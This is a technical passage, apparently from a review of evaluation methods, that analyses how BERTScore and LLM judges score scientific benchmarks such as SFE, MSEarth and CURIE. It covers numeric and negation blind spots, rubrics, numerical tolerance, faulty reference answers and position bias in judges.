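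BERTScore can also give a high score to a sentence with the wrong number. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with financial texts by changing only the numbers in 9,227 sentences from company filings, news and social media. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% have a BERTScore of 0.97.

A bigger numerical error can get a higher BERTScore. "Revenue increased by 3.56%" and "Revenue increased by 4%" score 0.964, while the versions with 4% and 40% score 0.976. This happens because the encoder splits "3.56" into three tokens ("3", "." and "56") but keeps "4" and "40" as one token each, so the sentences with 4% and 40% differ in only one token.

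The same thing could happen with SFE's questions about stellar temperature, where the sample reference answer is 5402.044921875. An answer of 5400 is right but shares few tokens with the reference, while 9402.044921875 is badly wrong and shares most of them. SFE's results tables don't include BERTScores for these questions.

BERTScore does respond to numbers, however. Huang and colleagues made up to nine versions of a sentence, each with a different number, and checked whether the version with the number closest to the original scored higher than the one with the most distant number. With the standard BERT encoder, it did in 92% of cases when the changes were random and 83% when they followed fixed rules, such as adding a decimal place or a zero. BERTScore often gives a lower score to a number that is further off, but the difference is tiny compared with the effect of wording.

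Results were much worse when Huang and colleagues compared changes in two different sentences. BERTScore gave the smaller change the higher score in 67% of cases for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones. Guessing would give 50%. This test is less convincing because it measures the size of a change by subtraction. Going from 1,000,000 to 1,000,100 counts as a bigger change than going from 1 to 50, and a metric that ranked them the other way would arguably be right.

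In *DEMETR* (2022), a set of diagnostic tests for translation metrics, BERTScore was more than seven times as sensitive to putting a whole sentence in lower case (0.33 on a relative scale) as to an incorrect number (0.044). In a scientific answer, lower case could occasionally be a real error (Co is cobalt, CO is carbon monoxide), but it is usually only a matter of style.

Units are likely to cause similar trouble. A length of 0.1 nm is the same as 1 Å, the unit crystallographers often use, but the two expressions share no token except perhaps "1". The expressions 0.1 nm and 0.1 mm differ by only one letter, but the second length is a million times longer. A program that converted all lengths to the same unit before comparing them would handle both cases correctly.

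BERTScore has difficulty with negation because its encoder handles it badly. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which BERT had to complete sentences such as "a robin is a ..." and "a robin is not a ...", and gave the same kind of completion for both. The paper also cites a test with 20 sentence pairs in which BERTScore and similar metrics gave high similarity to sentences and their negations. That is a very small sample, but the paper describes a second study with the same pattern, in which negated sentences still scored relatively high while other alterations lowered the metrics' scores.

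BERTScore handles opposites much as it handles negations. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translated emotional texts, found that translations with one critical error still had an average BERTScore of 0.85. The study attributes this to antonyms having similar embeddings. An equivalent error in materials science would be writing "the material is unstable" instead of "the material is stable".

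Detecting missing names is another weakness. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) tested metrics on texts generated from tables of data and found that most failed to detect when a text dropped the names of people, places or things, or contained extra random text. BERTScore was among the metrics that agreed best with human ratings overall, so a good correlation with human ratings doesn't rule out such failures.

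BERTScore misses specific errors, but it is often reasonable on average. The same paper found that BERTScore barely changes when a text spells out a number as a word, which is what a marker would want. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020), removing the word "a" from image captions cut BLEU by 54% but BERTScore by only 13%. In the study of emotional texts, the average BERTScore of authentic translations fell consistently as they conveyed the sentiment less well.

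*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) used an automatic attack to look for changes that damage a text without lowering its BERTScore. It found many involving numbers, dates and pronouns, and in some examples the damaged text scored slightly higher, by 0.2% to 0.5%. But when the researchers turned these examples into general rules and applied them to a whole dataset, BERTScore missed the damage in only some of the texts.

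### Comparisons with radiologists and Earth scientists

The most relevant human ratings come from radiology, where experts can count the errors in a report. In *Evaluating Progress in Automatic Chest X-ray Radiology Report Generation* (Feiyang Yu and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists compared 200 candidate reports with the original reports on 50 sets of chest X-rays. They counted errors such as false findings, missed findings and wrong locations, and noted which mattered clinically.

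Kendall's correlation between BERTScore and the radiologists' error counts was about 0.5 in magnitude. Ignoring ties, BERTScore therefore ranked roughly three quarters of the pairs of reports in the same order as the radiologists did. It did somewhat better than BLEU and about as well as RadGraph F1, which extracts the medical findings from both reports and compares them. A combination of several metrics, including BERTScore, agreed with the radiologists better than any single metric.

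This result is much better than the tests with altered numbers would suggest, probably in part because of the study's design. The candidates were real reports that radiologists had written about other X-rays, so they were similar in style. A missed or invented finding also usually changes a whole phrase, while a wrong temperature changes one number. The radiology result may not carry over to SFE, where the models' styles vary a lot and the errors can be very small.

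There is also some evidence from Earth science. Zhao and colleagues had four PhD candidates in the field mark 160 sampled answers from their benchmark, MSEarth, as right or wrong. The raters' agreement was 0.695 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. An LLM judge agreed with the raters more closely than any of the traditional metrics did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an LLM's verdict is a more reasonable measure for such questions, because what matters is whether the answer is right.

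The prompt for writing MSEarth's questions asks for answers of at most four words. Such short answers should favour BERTScore, because an error affects a large share of the tokens. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between BERTScore and the judge's score is 0.67, clearly higher than in SFE or CSMBench.

For MSEarth's figure captions, the rank correlation is similar, at 0.64. However, 16 of the 17 models have BERTScores between 83.25 and 83.96 out of 100, while the judge's scores for the same 16 models range from 1.91 to 3.40 on a scale of 1 to 5. BERTScore's ranking therefore depends on differences of a few hundredths of a point, and a different encoder or a slightly different prompt could easily reorder the models.

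### The effect of length and style

SFE's instructions about length conflict on six tasks, five on materials and one on protein structure. The general prompt for open questions requires an answer "using a phrase", but these tasks then require a paragraph. A model can't follow both instructions, and its BERTScore depends partly on which one it follows.

The references don't consistently match either instruction. The instructions for the mixture task specify a paragraph of explanation, but the reference is a single sentence naming the three materials. The reference for the protein task is a paragraph of about 100 words.

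F1 is a poor choice when some models explain their answers and others don't. As an illustration with made-up values, suppose one model answers the mixture task with a careful paragraph that names the right materials. Its recall might be 0.95, but most of its explanation has no counterpart in the reference, so its precision might be 0.70 and its F1 0.81. Another model answers with a short sentence that names one wrong material, and gets 0.91 for precision, recall and F1. The wrong answer scores 0.10 higher, which is more than the whole range of scores among the 15 models in SFE.

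Reporting recall alone would remove the penalty for explanations, but it would reward models for writing as much as possible. It is better to have the model put its final answer on a separate line and compare only that line with the reference. The prompts should also ask for answers of the same length as the references.

CSMBench has a milder version of this problem. Its references have 100 to 300 tokens, but the models have to write 100 to 300 words. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, and technical terms take more, so a 300-word answer has at least a third more tokens than the longest reference. This could be why Doubao has such a low BERTScore, but Zheng and colleagues don't report the length of its answers.

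The content of these references is a bigger concern, because a paragraph in a research article often explains why the authors did an experiment or how it relates to earlier work, which the figure doesn't show. A model that describes only what is visible, as it should, can't match those sentences, and it may score lower than a model that writes in the general style of a materials science article.

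References can also reflect the style of a particular model. In MSEarth, GPT-4o wrote the reference captions from the original captions and the articles' text. Among the 17 models, GPT-4o's own captions rank second by BERTScore but seventh according to the judge, a Qwen model. The BERTScores differ so little that this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that GPT-4o's captions are phrased like the references.

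### Encoders trained on specialist text

A scientific encoder such as SciBERT should represent technical terms better than the default encoder. It splits fewer scientific words into fragments and may better capture the relation between "band edges" and "band gap". It is much less clear whether it would also separate right answers from wrong ones.

The closest evidence comes from finance. Huang and colleagues repeated their tests with FinBERT, a BERT model further trained on 1.8 million financial documents. When they compared the closest and most distant numbers, FinBERT's accuracy on rule-based changes was 84.3%, against 83.1% for ordinary BERT, but it did very slightly worse on random changes. In comparisons between sentences, it was still no better than guessing on rule-based changes, so the extra training evidently didn't teach the encoder the relative size of numbers such as 4 and 40.

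SciBERT would probably have the same difficulty with numbers, and with opposites such as "direct" and "indirect", which occur in almost the same contexts in physics papers.

Training an encoder on the specific distinction is more promising than training it on the field in general. In the negation experiments, BERT completed negated sentences correctly after researchers trained it to classify negations. A developer could similarly train an encoder on pairs of scientific statements that differ in a number, a unit or a gap type.

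Researchers can also test an encoder before relying on it. For each of SFE's open questions, an expert could write a correct paraphrase of the reference answer and a version made wrong by a minimal change. The share of questions for which the paraphrase gets the higher BERTScore would show whether the encoder is suitable. Given the evidence above, that share could well be below half.

### The case for reporting BERTScore anyway

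BERTScore does have practical advantages over an LLM judge. It gives the same result every time, as long as the encoder and software stay the same. It can score a thousand answers within minutes on one graphics card. Anyone can repeat the calculation years later, whereas a company may withdraw the model that served as the judge. BERTScore also can't be biased toward answers from its own model family, since the usual encoders don't write answers.

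The claim about model families is true of the encoder but not always of the references, as GPT-4o's role in MSEarth shows. Reproducibility is an advantage, but it only makes the score reliable, and the main doubt about BERTScore is whether it is valid.

Because GPT-4o might favour other GPT models when judging answers, Zheng and colleagues also use embeddings to measure whole-text similarity, and they consider the results reliable when the two scores agree. By this rule, GPT-5.1's first place in the judge's ranking isn't reliable, because it comes only fifth on whole-text similarity. But that doesn't show that the judge was biased, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B also scores higher than GPT-5.1 on similarity and was far worse at choosing captions. The similarity score disagrees with the judge for other reasons too often to confirm bias or rule it out.

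BERTScore is better at detecting gross failures. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.548 in SFE stands out, as does Llama-3.2-Vision's 78.9 for captions in MSEarth, where every other model scores at least 83.2. The judges also gave both models the lowest scores. Blank answers, answers in the wrong language and answers that stop halfway can all lower BERTScore enough for a researcher to notice.

BERTScore can also help distinguish a change in the answers from a change in the grading. When the SFE team reran Gemini-2.0-Flash with the longer token limit, the judge's score on the open questions fell from 35.67 to 21.58, which is surprising because a longer limit shouldn't make answers worse. The BERTScore also fell, from 0.70 to 0.668, and a stricter judge can't explain that drop because BERTScore is computed with a fixed encoder. If the team used the same encoder and settings both times, the answers themselves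 must have changed.

If the BERTScore had stayed at 0.70, it would still have been unclear whether the answers or the judge had changed, because answers can get much worse without a visible drop in BERTScore. A more direct way to detect drift in a judge is to save a few hundred answers and have the judge grade them again at regular intervals.

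## How a language model grades an answer

An LLM judge receives a grading prompt containing instructions, the answer and anything else the researchers choose to include. The judge writes its verdict as text, which a program reads and averages with the other verdicts. Unlike BERTScore, a judge can in principle accept "the band edges coincide in momentum" as a match for "direct band gap" and reject "indirect band gap". How well it does this depends on the model and on four choices researchers make when setting it up.

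### Four choices in setting up a judge

In reference-based grading, the judge receives both the expert's answer and the model's. Checking an answer against a reference is usually much easier than answering the question. A model estimating a star's temperature has to know which lines appear in the spectrum at which temperatures and then read them off a plot, while a judge only has to compare the model's answer of 5,400 with the reference of 5402.04. GPT-4o scored only 21.5 out of 100 when it did this task itself, but that doesn't disqualify it from grading other models' answers.

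Comparing an answer with the reference isn't always easy. In SMILES notation, CCO and OCC both represent ethanol, while COC, which contains the same letters, represents dimethyl ether. A judge has to work out the structures to tell whether two strings represent the same molecule, whereas a chemistry program can convert each string to a standard form and compare them exactly. The program would be better for marking SFE's questions with SMILES answers.

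Without a reference answer, the judge has to recall or work out the correct answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a method in which the judge first answers the question and then grades against its own answer. Judges became better at grading answers to questions they had answered correctly and worse at grading the rest, because they were comparing those answers with a wrong one.

Researchers also choose whether to show the judge the image. A judge that sees the image could check a claim in the answer that the reference doesn't cover, such as the k-point of a band gap, but only if it can read the plot. Without the image, it depends on the reference for everything specific to that plot.

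In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers, so it doesn't need a fixed standard for each score. But pairwise verdicts only rank the models and don't show how often each one is right. If a star's temperature is 5,402 K and two models answer 7,000 K and 9,000 K, the first wins, although neither answer is useful. Comparing all 16 models in SFE pairwise would also take 120 verdicts per question, while pointwise grading would take 16.

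The last choice is the form of the verdict. For a binary verdict, the judge only decides whether the answer is acceptable. For a numeric score, the judge must weigh errors against each other, such as a wrong unit against a missing explanation. With an itemised rubric, an expert does that weighing in advance, and the judge only checks whether the answer satisfies each item.

### The judge in SFE

SFE uses reference-based, pointwise grading on a numeric scale, without the image. According to the prompt in *Scientists' First Exam*, each answer goes through these steps:

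1. A program fills a template with the text of the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.
2. GPT-4o finds the final answer, since the model may have written out its reasoning first.
3. It compares that answer with the reference. In multiple-choice questions, either the letter or the content of the option can match. In all others, the meaning counts and the format doesn't.
4. It deducts points if the answer is only partly correct or adds something incorrect.
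5. It accepts a number that matches "within reasonable precision". If the question requires a unit, the unit must be right too.
6. It returns a whole number from 0 to 10.

The prompt assigns 0 to an "entirely incorrect" answer and 10 to a "highly correct" one, but gives no criteria for telling a 3 from a 7. GPT-4o also returns only the number, so a researcher who disagrees with a 4 can't see which errors lowered the score.

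This vagueness affects partial credit most. In one chemistry task, the model sees a molecule and answers eight yes-or-no questions about how liver enzymes act on it. In the sample, the right answer to six of them is "no". A model that always answers "no" would score 75 out of 100 if each question counted equally, and 0 if only a perfect list counted. SFE's prompt allows either score, or any score in between.

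The prompt also instructs GPT-4o to give partial credit for answers "close in content" on multiple-choice questions with several correct letters, but doesn't specify how much. A model that picks A, B and D when the key is A, B, D and F would get 0.75 by set IoU, while GPT-4o could reasonably give it a 5 or an 8. Questions with one correct letter don't need a judge. Zhao and colleagues grade MSEarth's multiple-choice questions with a program that extracts the chosen letter.

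The rule on units is sensible. One of SFE's samples gives how strongly a molecule binds to a protein as "Ki=50uM", meaning 50 micromolar. The judge has to reject an answer of 50 nanomolar, which has the same digits but describes binding a thousand times stronger, and accept 0.05 millimolar, which is the same value in a different unit.

### Nine points for a right answer

The highest score any model gets on any task in *Scientists' First Exam* appears to be 90.00. At least 23 of the about 1,950 scores in the tables that list each task separately are 90.00, and none is higher.

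GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Doubao all scored exactly 90.00 on finding the charges of the elements in a crystal, in both English and Chinese. These identical scores would be a strange coincidence if right answers earned 10 points. The task has eight questions, judging by how the published averages add up, so one wrong answer would give 87.5.

A task on counting atoms from a mass spectrum gives clearer evidence. Each of its ten answers is a single whole number, which leaves little room for partial credit. Of the 25 scores above zero, 23 are multiples of 9, such as 9, 18, 27 and 54. If a right answer earned 10 points, most would be multiples of 10. The other two scores, 16 and 38, probably include some partial credit.

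GPT-4o almost certainly gave right answers a 9. The 23 scores of 90.00 cover about 188 answers, and any 10s among them would have to be offset exactly by lower grades. The prompt describes GPT-4o as a "strict evaluator", which may have made it less likely to give full marks. Or GPT-4o may have given 10s that the scoring program reduced to 9. The saved grades would show which explanation is correct.

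The lost point hardly affects the ranking, since every model loses it, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. A perfect model would score 90, and readers who didn't know this might conclude that it failed a tenth of the questions. LLaVA-OneVision's 76.5 on detecting new events in the sky corresponds to 17 right answers out of 20, or 85%. Guessing between yes and no on that task should score about 45, not 50. Correcting for the lost point would raise a model's average by at most a ninth, so o3's 34.08 could rise to about 38.

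### Numerical tolerance

SFE sets no numerical tolerance, so GPT-4o has to judge whether an answer of 5,800 K, an error of 7.4%, is close enough to the star's temperature of 5,402 K. It could grade the same error differently for another star, or for the same star on another day.

The scores suggest that the judge often gave such answers partial credit. The task has 20 questions, so if right answers earned 9 points and wrong ones earned none, every score would be a multiple of 4.5, but none of the 14 English scores above zero is. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's leading score of 49 therefore includes partial credit for at least one temperature. It is unknown how close an answer had to be to earn partial credit.

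A stated tolerance would remove the doubt. With a relative tolerance $\tau$, a prediction $p$ is right if it differs from the reference $r$ by no more than that share of $r$:

$$|p-r| \le \tau\,|r|$$

The choice of $\tau$ determines how much a model can gain by guessing. Suppose the stars in a test have temperatures spread evenly from 4,000 to 6,500 K, and a model always answers 5,200 K without using the spectrum.

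| Tolerance | Accepted for this star | Is 5,800 K right? | Success rate of always answering 5,200 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,294 to 5,510 K | No | 8% |
| 5% | 5,132 to 5,672 K | No | 21% |
| 10% | 4,862 to 5,942 K | Yes | 42% |

Astronomers can often determine the temperature of a Sun-like star to within about 100 K from a good spectrum, which is close to the 2% row. A tolerance of 5% seems fair for a model that reads a plot by eye, but at 10% too many guesses would be marked correct.

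A percentage tolerance doesn't suit every quantity. Another SFE task asks for a star's metallicity, the logarithm of its metal content relative to the Sun's. The sample reference answer is −0.079, which means 83% of the Sun's metal content. A tolerance of 5% would accept only answers from about −0.083 to −0.075. An answer of 0, meaning the same metal content as the Sun, would count as 100% off, although it overestimates the metal content by only 20%. A fixed margin, such as 0.1 in either direction, makes more sense for this task.

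In an afternoon, an expert could set a tolerance for each of SFE's numerical tasks. A program could then apply them the same way to every answer, and the judge would at most have to find the number in the text.

### Binary and structured verdicts

The judge in MSEarth, the Earth science benchmark, has a simpler task. Zhao and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-72B to score each answer to an open question 0 or 1, depending on whether it is reasonable. Cui, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) present two other methods in *CURIE*. The CURIE benchmark has 580 problems, most of which require a model to read a full research paper and extract or derive something from it.

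| Score | Verdict | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| SFE | Whole number from 0 to 10 | At the judge's discretion |
| MSEarth, open questions | 0 or 1 | None |
| MSEarth, captions | 1 to 5 | At the judge's discretion |
| CURIE, LMScore | Good, okay or bad | Half marks for "okay" |
| CURIE, LLMSim | Matching entries in two lists | By precision and recall |

A binary score is easy to interpret. Gemini-3-Flash's 52.6% on MSEarth means that the judge accepted slightly more than half of its answers, whereas an SFE score of 45 could mean that half the answers earned 9 points and the rest none, or that every answer was mediocre. But a binary judge has to grade a nearly complete explanation the same as either a perfect one or nonsense. This matters little in MSEarth, where the answers are only a few words long, but it would matter more for SFE's paragraphs about weather systems.

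For captions, which are much longer, MSEarth's judge gives a factual score from 1 to 5. Because the scale starts at 1, the best model's 3.40 is (3.40 − 1) / 4 = 60% of the way up, not 3.40 / 5 = 68%.

LMScore uses the judge's uncertainty to get a finer grade out of three labels. GPT-4o has to label an answer "good" if it has few minor errors, "okay" if it has many, and "bad" if it has major ones. The program doesn't simply take the label that GPT-4o writes. It looks up the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each of the three words, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes

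$$\mathrm{LMScore} = 1\cdot p(\text{good}) + 0.5\cdot p(\text{okay}) + 0\cdot p(\text{bad})$$

If the probabilities of "good", "okay" and "bad" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.75. A second answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 would get 0.95, although GPT-4o's most likely label for both is "good". A score of 0.5 is ambiguous. GPT-4o could have given "okay" a probability of 1, or it could have given "good" and "bad" 0.5 each, in which case a human should probably check the answer.

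LMScore separates models that BERTScore barely distinguishes. When extracting the central equation from physics papers, the small model LongLLaMa has an LMScore of 0.00 and Claude 3 Opus has 0.50, while their BERTScores are 0.77 and 0.87. Cui and colleagues nevertheless advise more analysis before others adopt LMScore, and they leave it out of CURIE's headline average.

LLMSim scores answers made up of many separate facts, such as all the material properties a paper reports. The reference and the model's answer are both lists of entries with fields such as material, property and value. For each reference entry, the judge goes through the fields, notes which of the model's entries match them, and then names the most similar entry or "None". A program counts the matches and computes precision, recall and F1.

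The judge is useful here because the same fact can be written in different ways. For example, a grid of points may appear as [2,2,1] in a paper and as 2×2×1 in a model's answer. The score for the whole answer is calculated arithmetically, so the judge never has to decide it.

The method would suit SFE's task of reading the peaks of an X-ray pattern. The sample reference answer lists ten peaks of tin dioxide, each with an angle and a set of indices. If a model lists twelve peaks and nine of them match, its precision is 9/12 = 0.75, its recall is 9/10 = 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82. SFE's judge has to give the same answer a single score between 0 and 10, with no rule for calculating it.

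On CURIE's task of listing material properties, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash have similar F1 scores, 25.9 and 23.2, but they make different errors. GPT-4o missed most of the properties, with a recall of 24 and a precision of 39. Gemini found about half of them, with a recall of 51, but most of its entries were wrong, giving it a precision of 16. A scientist who planned to check every entry by hand might prefer Gemini's list.

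LLMSim's formula takes the best match for each reference entry separately, so two reference entries can match the same entry in the model's list. Set IoU in M3-VQA avoids this problem. LLMSim could fix it by allowing each entry in the model's list to match only one reference entry.

### Rubrics

A rubric applies the same idea to explanations. An expert splits a good answer into items and gives each a number of points. If item $i$ is worth $w_i$ points and $m_i$ is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the score is

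$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

One of SFE's weather tasks would benefit from this. The model sees three maps and has to explain why it rained in eastern China. The reference is a paragraph that combines several causes, which an expert could turn into a rubric like this one:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| The rain fell ahead of a westerly trough | 3 |
| The moisture came from the South China Sea | 3 |
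| The subtropical high over the Pacific steered the moisture towards eastern China | 2 |
| Air was rising strongly over the rain area | 2 |

An answer that identifies the trough and the rising air, but wrongly says the moisture came from the Bay of Bengal and doesn't mention the subtropical high, would get 5 points out of 10. Under SFE's current prompt, a judge could justify any score from 3 to 7, and readers couldn't tell from the score that the model had misread the moisture map.

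Several recent benchmarks use rubrics. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote separate criteria for each medical conversation, some of which carry negative points for harmful or false statements. FrontierScience, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, grades its research questions with ten-point rubrics and counts an answer as correct if it earns at least seven points. This threshold makes the results as easy to read as binary ones, while the rubric items still show where an answer failed.

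Without negative points, a model could name every sea near China as a source of moisture and still get the 3 points for the South China Sea. SFE's prompt also instructs GPT-4o to deduct points for incorrect additions, but again doesn't specify how many.

Rubrics take experts time to write. At 15 minutes per rubric, SFE's 126 open questions would take about 32 hours. A rubric can also be too narrow. If a model explains the rain correctly through a mechanism the expert didn't think of, it gets no credit for the explanation, whereas a judge with more freedom might accept it. This risk seems acceptable for SFE because most of its open questions have one correct explanation, or at least one correct core.

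### Errors in the reference answer

All these methods depend on the reference answer being right. SFE's reference answer for the size of crystal grains, 0.1 nanometres, is wrong because even one unit cell (the repeating block of a crystal) is 0.476 nm wide in tin dioxide.

The likely cause is a unit error. The task requires the Scherrer equation, which relates the size $D$ of the grains to the width $\beta$ of a peak in the X-ray pattern:

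$$D=\frac{K\lambda}{\beta\cos\theta}$$

Here $K$ is about 0.9, $\lambda$ is the X-ray wavelength (0.154 nm for the usual copper source) and $\theta$ is half the angle at which the peak appears. Smaller grains give wider peaks. For a peak at 26.5°, where the corresponding peak of tin dioxide lies, a grain size of 0.1 nm requires $\beta$ = 1.42. In this equation $\beta$ must be in radians, and 1.42 radians is 82°, about the width of an entire diffraction plot. But a width of 1.42 degrees is ordinary for very small grains. If the reference's writer forgot to convert degrees to radians, the calculated size is 57 times too small, and the true size is about 6 nm.

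If the judge follows its instructions, it will mark an answer of 6 nm as wrong and give full marks to a model that made the same mistake as the reference.

Another sample has a similar error. A chemistry question asks for a molecule's solubility in milligrams per litre, but the reference is −4.62. A concentration can't be negative, so this is presumably a logarithm. If it is the logarithm of moles per litre, as is common in chemistry, and the molecule weighs 300 grams per mole, like a typical drug, the answer in the requested unit is about 7 mg/L. The same reference gives the rate at which the molecule passes through a layer of cells as −4.46, although the question asks for centimetres per second. All models except Gemini-2.5-Pro scored between 13 and 21 out of 100 on this task in English. One would expect such a narrow range if part of each reference were impossible to match, though the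 task is also very hard.

Judges don't always follow a faulty reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and instructed 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference they were given. For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the false reference, which it should have accepted, and one that gave the true answer, which it should have rejected. These are some of the results on SciQ, a set of science exam questions:

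| Judge | Accuracy with a random wrong reference | Accuracy with a plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.8% (from 98.5%) | 77.1% (from 99.1%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.1% (from 92.7%) | 69.1% (from 84.7%) |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% (from 97.6%) | 98.1% (from 99.4%) |

The figures in brackets are for the correct references. With the wrong references, a judge that ignored them and relied on its own knowledge would score 0%, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%, close to GPT-4o's 49.8%. Lee and colleagues found that the largest drop came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference. These rejections don't help a model that gives the true answer, because a judge that rejects the false answer for being false can still reject the true one for not matching the reference.

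Accuracy fell because the reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. When the false reference matched what the judge had learned, accuracy hardly fell. More detailed instructions, worked examples and reasoning before the verdict didn't solve the problem.

Such overrides also occur in ordinary use. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of which was wrong. The judge had accepted a true answer that didn't match the reference, on a question about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat*. With only 30 verdicts, the real error rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 17%.

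SFE's judge probably overrides its references less often than GPT-4o did on SciQ. GPT-4o may have learned the answer to an exam question, but the grain size of a particular sample is only in the plot, which the judge doesn't see. The judge might be able to recognize that 0.1 nm is impossible for a crystal, but the prompt has no instruction to check. For most of SFE's measurements, the judge has no information that could contradict the reference, so errors in the references will affect the scores.

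SFE's faulty references have to be corrected, because a better judge would not make up for them. GPT-5 followed false references almost perfectly. A benchmark with sound references needs a judge that does this, but such a judge would also reproduce SFE's errors more faithfully. An efficient way to find the faulty references is to have an expert first recheck the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the reference.

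## Known biases of LLM judges

A bias in an LLM judge is a change in the grade caused by something that has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. To measure one, researchers take equally correct answers that differ in a single feature, such as length, and compare the grades:

$$\text{bias} = \text{mean grade with the feature} - \text{mean grade without it}$$

Random grading errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers, but a bias doesn't. Suppose a harmless extra paragraph raises the grades GPT-4o gives by an average of 0.3 points on SFE's 0-to-10 scale. A model that always writes such a paragraph would gain 3 points out of 100, which is more than o3's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34.08 to 31.62). If every model wrote one, all the scores would rise but the ranking would stay the same. A bias therefore distorts a benchmark's ranking most when the feature that triggers it is much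 more common in some models' answers than in others'.

### Position

A judge with position bias prefers an answer because it comes first, or second, in the prompt. Swapping the two answers and asking again tests for this bias.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind CSMBench) published an early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in 2023. Their MT-Bench consists of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, to get two answers of similar quality, and showed each pair to three LLM judges in both orders.

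| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

This is a harsh test, because a judge that sees two nearly identical answers has little except position to go on.

The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This removes the advantage of position but doubles the number of calls and produces more ties. Adding three worked examples to the prompt also raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive.

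### A comparison of 21 judges

The largest recent study of LLM judges is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). In March and April 2026, the researchers collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, made by nine companies, on three sets of paired answers. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with experts' preferences, including ties, 350 pairs from JudgeBench in which one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench of a good answer and a rejected one.

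Each judge graded all three sets once, for comparison with the human labels. The researchers also ran MT-Bench in both orders for every judge, and repeated MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times for most judges. They set the temperature to 0 and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length before grading.

Position bias here is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favor the answer shown first. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. GPT-4o, the judge used in SFE, had a bias of 0.045. Two newer models were more biased than GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.094.

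| Judge | Position bias | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Test–retest reliability | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 | 0.875 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 | 0.606 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 | 0.578 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 | 0.289 |

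(The first three columns of figures are for MT-Bench.)

This definition can hide verdict changes that cancel out in the average. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict after a swap almost as often as Qwen 3 8B did, but its position bias is only 0.020 because the changes went in both directions. Some of them were probably noise, since its verdicts also varied more when the input was unchanged. A study of position bias should therefore report both the average bias and how often verdicts change after a swap.

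Of all the judges, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest test–retest reliability and the largest position bias. This combination isn't very surprising, since a judge can repeat a biased verdict as reliably as a fair one, but Norman and colleagues call it the "consistency–bias paradox".

Judges were also less stable on harder material. The average share of verdicts that changed after a swap rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the share tripled to 38.0%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

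A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o fell from eighth to 18th, with a kappa of only 0.309 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is the better guide to scientific grading because it tests correctness rather than preference. SFE gives GPT-4o the reference answer, without which GPT-4o's JudgeBench result would be alarming for SFE.

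### The gap between raw agreement and kappa

*Reliability without Validity* reports that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. GPT-4o, for example, has a raw agreement of 83.2% and a kappa of 0.451. Norman and colleagues explain that balanced labels raise the agreement expected by chance, which kappa subtracts.

This explanation is wrong, because balanced labels lower chance agreement. If two raters use the labels in the same proportions $p_1, p_2, \dots$, they agree by chance with probability

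$$p_e = p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots$$

For three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), this is 1/3, the lowest possible value for three labels. If one label made up 80% and the others 10% each, it would be 0.66.

If chance agreement $p_e$ were 1/3, a raw agreement of 83.2% would give a kappa of (0.832 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.75, only 8 points lower. Chance agreement would have to be 69% for the formula alone to reduce 83.2% to 0.451.

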